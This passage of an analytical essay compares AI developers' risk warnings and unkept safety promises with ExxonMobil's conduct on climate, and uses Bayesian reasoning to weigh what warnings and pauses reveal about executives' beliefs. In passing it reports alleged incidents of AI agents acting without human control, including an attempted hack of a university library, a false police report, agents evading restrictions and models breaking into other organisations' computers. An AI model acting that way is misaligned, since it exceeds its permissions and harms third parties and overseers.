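The closest equivalent in AI policy to a tonne of carbon dioxide is the amount of computing used to train a model. Biden's order, the FRONTIER Act and Utah's bill all use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, while the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. These thresholds help officials decide which companies to regulate, but they don't measure danger. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it, whereas two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in what they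 can do and in how well their developers control them.

A second difficulty is that a government can fear AI, a rival's lead in AI, or both. In an invented example, a government sees a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would cost its country $10 trillion. Slowing its own companies would reduce that chance to 9%, which is worth $100 billion on average. But it would also add ten percentage points to the chance that a rival takes the lead. A rival's lead would cost the country $2 trillion, so the added risk costs $200 billion on average. The government will therefore race despite its fear, just as it would if it saw no chance of catastrophe.

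The two governments would act differently if the rival credibly offered to slow down too. The frightened one would accept, because it would no longer risk losing the lead, and the other would refuse. Trump's opposition to global rules looks more like the second response. But he might doubt that China would keep its word, and no one has yet offered him an agreement with inspections.

American chip policy is more consistent with fear of China than with fear of AI. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The rule slows China without slowing American developers. Yet in December 2025 the administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive. By May 2026 officials had approved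 nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues, though none had shipped by then. The administration was willing to risk some of America's lead for sales, so commercial interests may explain its permissiveness towards American developers as much as fear of China does.

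## Where the climate comparison holds for AI and where it fails

Since at least 2023, writers have compared AI companies with ExxonMobil, usually as an accusation. The comparison covers several situations, because oil companies, AI developers and governments have had different reasons to speak up or keep quiet.

| Case | Direction of the gap | Who would bear the harm | What speaking up does for the speaker | How outsiders learned of the gap |
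|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exxon on warming | Inverse, at least between its scientists and its public statements | Almost entirely other people, often decades later | Invites limits on its main product | Reporters published internal files in 2015, and lawsuits produced more |
| BP's promise to cut output | Ordinary | Almost entirely other people | Wins goodwill | BP announced each retreat itself |
| National climate pledges | Ordinary | Everyone, though most countries bear a small share | Wins credit now, while most costs come later | Emissions statistics |
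| AI developers | Ordinary for some promises; inverse if executives hide their fears | Everyone, including the developers | May attract investors and influence, but may also bring regulation | Staff and reporters described unkept promises; nobody has documented hidden fears |
| Governments on AI | Ordinary where they promised something specific, otherwise unclear | Everyone | Wins credit at little cost | Comparison of promises with laws and budgets |

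The claim that AI executives hide their fears comes mainly from Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, who published no documents to support it.

Lawsuits could produce internal records from AI developers. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents in which AI agents acted without human control, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. These are allegations, and several are based on press reports. But if a judge lets the case proceed, the groups can ask for the companies' internal messages, as Massachusetts did with ExxonMobil.

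### A promise to be careful later

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander (2023) compared OpenAI's promise to take great care as it approached AGI to an excellent but imaginary climate statement from ExxonMobil. The imaginary company has listened to environmentalists and makes firm commitments, but it will act on them only "when climate change starts to be a real threat". An environmentalist would ask how anyone could recognise that moment, and why the company planned to keep drilling until then. Alexander had the same reaction to OpenAI's document.

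Alexander found the promise more believable from OpenAI than he would from ExxonMobil. Every bit of warming does some damage, whereas AI might be fairly harmless until it reaches a certain level of ability, so a company could reasonably sell chatbots now and slow down later. The counterargument is that even harmless chatbots bring dangerous AI closer. He cited forecasts on the website Metaculus, where the expected date of superintelligence had moved from about 2043 to 2031. That would leave researchers eight years to learn to control it instead of twenty, though he suspected the forecasters had overreacted.

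He also set out the best arguments he could find for hurrying. A careful company with a two-year lead might do better to spend those two years just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers would have more relevant systems to study. Rapid research now might use up the easy improvements, so later progress would depend on computing power, which grows slowly and visibly. An early, frightening accident might lead governments and companies to cooperate while they still had time.

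Alexander doubted all three, mainly because rivals had caught up with each leader within months and the plans relied on everyone behaving well later. Anthropic's experience supports his doubts. Its original safety framework set a rule for that later behavior, with defined triggers, but in 2026 the company dropped its general promise to pause, partly because its tests couldn't clearly show when a model had reached a trigger.

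The argument about an early accident has held up better. The break-in at Hugging Face did far less harm than the accident Alexander had in mind, yet within three months OpenAI had paused some of its training and six companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House. These steps show some caution, but much less than the argument for hurrying requires.

Alexander suggested that OpenAI publish firmer triggers for its commitments. The equivalent for ExxonMobil would be a legally binding promise to change course once warming passed 1.5°C, though even that would need a rule about whether one hot year counted or only a long-term average. OpenAI's charter already had a kind of trigger. It promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building AGI, and gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition. Alexander asked who would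 decide whether a rival had met it. That is harder to settle than a temperature reading, because honest people could easily disagree about a rival's odds.

### Exxon's silence and Anthropic's warnings

Heatmap published Robinson Meyer's essay *Climate Is Looming Over the AI Existential Risk Conversation* (2026) eight days after Coxon resigned. Meyer describes Exxon without naming it at first, and it sounds like Anthropic. Everyone depends on the company, and a researcher there concludes that its products could be catastrophic.

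The resemblance ends with what the executives told the public. Exxon's leaders said the science was uncertain, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published his fears well before Coxon left. Coxon objected mostly to what the company was doing despite those fears. That makes Anthropic more like a government that misses its climate pledge than like Exxon.

Amodei has accused his own industry of behaving more like Exxon. Minval Politika's *Глава Anthropic* quotes him as saying that the industry deceived people for too long by hiding the technology's risks. The admission also makes Anthropic look good, because it has warned of those risks more than most of its rivals.

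Meyer finds a closer resemblance in diplomacy. Any agreement on AI has to include the United States and China, and China may suspect that American safety proposals are meant to keep it behind. Meyer says the same suspicion has long troubled climate negotiations. John Robson, who quotes the passage at length but rejects the comparison, replies that military rivalry over AI has almost nothing to do with China's conduct on climate. He has a point about the stakes, because a country that cuts emissions alone loses some money, while one that falls behind in military AI might lose a war. Countries are tempted to let others make the sacrifice in both cases, but the temptation is probably stronger for AI.

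Robson mainly objects that scientists, politicians and oil executives have talked about climate change for 30 years, so any conspiracy to hide it failed. This counts against the claim that Exxon kept the science secret, but Supran and Oreskes accuse the company only of misrepresenting science that anyone could read. Robson also dismisses the campaign as a few newspaper advertisements in the 1990s. Supran and Oreskes found about 28 advertisements that expressed doubt, some from after 2000, and Exxon's chief executive said similar things in speeches.

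Robson also remarks that some might take the insiders' concern as a sign that the risks of AI are "very real". He means this as a jab at Meyer, but the possibility is a serious one. How strongly the warnings support it depends on what the insiders would have said if they saw no danger.

### Whether warnings help the industry

Brian Chau, a writer whom Alexander cites, thought OpenAI would have reason to warn people anyway. A company that calls itself exciting is obviously advertising, but if it says its products might take over the world, it seems to be criticising itself and the products sound just as impressive. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball describes extinction as a story the AI industry has imposed. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that this story draws attention away from data centres and military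 AI while executives get rich.

But the story began outside the industry. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), an earlier essay by Alexander, traces it to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before Silicon Valley's tycoons did. A company can still exploit an idea that began elsewhere.

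Garrison Lovely (2024), in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, tested the accusation that talk of extinction serves big technology companies. If it did, their leaders should talk about it a lot. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and among their leaders only Elon Musk had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about AGI showing up, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven.

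This is good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Nvidia already had very profitable products, while a young company raising billions for a future product has more to gain from making that product sound powerful.

Lovely's evidence about how those two companies changed is more relevant. Sam Altman had warned of extinction before he helped found OpenAI, but in late 2023, as the company was growing rapidly, he said "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct". In 2024, Amodei published a long essay about how well things could go. If warnings were mainly a way to raise money, the two men should have warned more as they needed more money. Lovely thinks they grew more afraid of regulation, though he allows that their views may have changed.

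By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were warning about AI's risks again. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that within a fortnight in June, both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares. Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the companies wanted to win public favour, appeal to investors and get safety rules on their own terms. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the focus on extinction drew attention away from present dangers such as military AI. Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

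The timing fits the critics' account, but it is also consistent with a sincere warning, since the models had become much more capable and by September some had broken into other organisations' computers. Investors still valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it sold shares in November, according to Grist's *Even the 'good guys' of AI are locking in fossil fuels*. The sale shows that a company can warn of catastrophe and still attract investors, but not that the warning helped, because they were also buying into a fast-growing business.

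Warnings can also backfire on AI companies. Kommersant's *«Ажиотаж вокруг ИИ напоминает финансовый пузырь»*, a digest of foreign newspapers, reports that nearly three-quarters of people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said AI companies should do more to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Voters who think so may support rules that the companies dislike. An oil executive in 1990 could expect little but trouble from admitting the danger, whereas an AI executive has to weigh the investors a warning may attract against the regulation it may bring.

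AI companies could still promote doubt about risk, as Exxon did. Tobacco companies began doing this about cancer in the 1950s, and the method might work even better for AI, because many of the people best qualified to judge the danger work for the companies that regulation would hurt. A company could also promote the work of the many honest sceptics. No AI company is known to have run a campaign like Exxon's. Mark Zuckerberg has come closest. According to a book that Lovely cites, he asked Musk in 2014 to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would do harm. But the request was private, and Zuckerberg may well have thought the warnings were silly.

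### Who would be hurt, and who could prevent it

Lee Raymond could question climate science in 1997 at little risk to himself, whereas the head of an AI company who expects human extinction expects to die with everyone else. Someone who believes this might still keep building the technology, because a person can stand to lose everything and still be unable to prevent it.

None of the published comparisons quantifies this, so the numbers in this example are invented. An executive would pay $50 million to reduce the risk to her own life by one percentage point. If every company paused, the risk would fall by five points, which is worth $250 million to her. If only her company paused, it would fall by a tenth of a point, which is worth $5 million. Pausing would cost her $200 million either way, so she would join a general pause but refuse to pause alone, even though the risk frightens her.

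In the inequality from the first section, s is small for an oil executive, because other people suffer most of the damage. For an AI executive, e is small, because stopping alone would do little to reduce the risk. Both continue their work, but an agreement among all the companies would give the AI executive what she wants, while the oil executive would probably still object to one. If the AI executive expects the other companies to accept such an agreement, her support for it is better evidence of her belief than her failure to stop.

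An article in *The New York Times*, included in Kommersant's digest, makes a similar point about nuclear weapons. In 1946 Harold Urey, a chemist who had worked on the atomic bomb, told magazine readers that he was writing to frighten them. Scientists like him had to persuade essentially one government, while people worried about AI face many competing companies. The article says that a large AI company that gave up comparable control on its own would almost certainly fall hopelessly behind. That may be true of a long pause, but the pauses of 2026 suggest that a company can stop for a few weeks without falling hopelessly behind.

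At least one technology founder may not count the end of humanity as much of a loss. Lovely writes that, according to several sources, Google's co-founder Larry Page thinks AI could kill everyone and has called efforts to prevent this "speciesist". If so, he puts the probability of catastrophe (p) high and the loss from it (L) low. An observer who saw him press ahead would wrongly conclude that he thought AI was safe.

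### What anyone can check

Meyer's most important distinction between the two risks is about evidence. In a passage Robson quotes, Meyer calls climate change "a verifiable risk" and says that concern about AI depends on "a story about exponential change and runaway growth". Supran and colleagues could compare Exxon's forecasts with decades of temperature records, and most of the forecasts were accurate. Nobody will be able to confirm a forecast of human extinction this way, because no one would be alive if it came true.

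Nobody can yet check forecasts of AI risk, just as nobody could check Exxon's climate forecasts in 1982. But physicists in 1982 could already calculate how much extra heat a doubling of carbon dioxide would trap. AI forecasters have no comparable theory for calculating how much more dangerous a model becomes when trained with twice the computing power.

Experts also disagree about the basic argument. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, and so on until machines far surpassed people. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) objects that this idea hasn't been empirically validated in the sixty years since. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the idea relies on growth assumptions its defenders haven't adequately supported. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential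 risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support.

The sixty-year objection is weaker than when the preprint appeared in December 2025. By Anthropic's measure, the share of its research that its own models lead has grown quickly since then. This looks like the beginning of Good's process, though it might stall.

Insiders' estimates of the probability of extinction are even harder to defend. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* says insiders have no framework for assigning such numbers and often know little about the fields they expect the catastrophe to come from. Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon but found his account of how the companies think plausible.

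This uncertainty does not prove that AI is safe. In *هل تفوّق الذكاء الاصطناعي على التغير المناخي في تهديد البشرية بالفناء؟*, Harlan quotes the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, who considers AI more likely than climate change to end humanity. Leah Stokes, a professor of environmental policy, objects that climate change is already killing people while the threat from AI is hypothetical. Both can be right, because Ord is comparing the worst outcomes and Stokes is comparing the evidence.

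People can check some smaller forecasts, such as whether AI agents will evade their restrictions. Several agents did in 2026, which counts in favour of those who predicted it. But someone who expected AI to be a serious yet manageable security problem would have predicted it too, so the incidents are much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction.

The lack of a scientific consensus on AI risk also makes it harder to show that a company is misleading people. ExxonMobil misled people when it said in 2000 that scientists didn't appear to agree about fossil fuels, but an AI company would be telling the truth if it said today that experts disagree about extinction. To show that the company was dishonest, a critic would need evidence that its leaders privately thought the danger was much clearer than they said publicly.

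### How far a warning or a pause should move an observer

We can use Bayes' rule to judge what a warning or a pause reveals about the person behind it. None of the published comparisons does this, and all the numbers here are invented.

Call an AI leader a believer if he puts the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. The observer starts with some odds that he is one, and multiplies them by how much likelier a believer is than an unbeliever to do what he did:

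new odds = old odds × (chance that a believer does it / chance that an unbeliever does it)

Suppose the observer starts with even odds. If 80% of believers and 40% of unbelievers would issue a warning that requires no sacrifice, a warning raises the probability of belief from 50% to 67%, because it is twice as likely to come from a believer. If 25% of believers and only 5% of unbelievers would accept a pause that requires sacrifice, a pause raises the probability from 50% to 83%.

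| What the leader does | Believers who would do it | Unbelievers who would do it | Ratio | Probability that he is a believer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a free warning | 80% | 40% | 2 | 67% |
| Gives a warning that attracts investors | 80% | 70% | 1.1 | 53% |
| Accepts a costly pause | 25% | 5% | 5 | 83% |
| Pauses after an embarrassing accident | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 56% |
| Gives a warning that hurts his own business | 30% | 3% | 10 | 91% |
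| Does not pause | 75% | 95% | 0.8 | 44% |

A developer's failure to pause lowers the probability that it believes in the risk only from 50% to 44%, because most developers who believe in the risk wouldn't pause either. If pausing alone were more useful, more of them would do it, and refusing would be stronger evidence that a developer doesn't believe in the risk.

The critics' argument that doom sells implies that many leaders who don't believe in the risk would also warn about it. If the critics are right, the ratio is close to 1 and a warning is almost no evidence of what a leader believes. A warning would be evidence that the leader is lying only if unbelievers were more likely than believers to warn. That could happen if frightened executives toned down their language, as Coxon says many do.

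Warnings against the speaker's interest have the highest ratio in the table. Exxon's scientists gave such a warning when they told their managers that preventing the greenhouse effect would require major cuts in fossil fuel use. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it may become worse at measuring its models' alignment, but this is a less clear example, because a company that didn't believe in the risk might also have disclosed it to avoid a lawsuit.

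An observer who sees both a free warning and a costly pause can multiply the two ratios to get odds of 10 to 1, or 91%, but only if the two are independent evidence. They may not be, because a leader who warned of catastrophe without believing in it might still pause later to avoid looking foolish. Warnings from several leaders aren't fully independent either. Once Amodei had called for slower progress in September 2026, Altman risked looking reckless if he disagreed.

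The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic backed Coxon's warning. Their support adds some weight to the warning because they work at competing companies, but it adds less if they reached their views by reading the same books and talking to each other.

Observers who start from different odds can also reasonably disagree about the same act. If an observer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the leader believes in the danger, the free warning raises that to 18% and the costly pause raises it to 36%. She could accept every number in the table and still think he probably doesn't believe in it.

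Knowing for certain what an AI leader believes would not settle how dangerous AI is. The private views of Exxon's scientists were evidence about the climate because their methods were sound and outsiders were reaching similar results. If AI leaders would be equally frightened whether or not a catastrophe was coming, proof of their fear should not change an observer's estimate of the danger.
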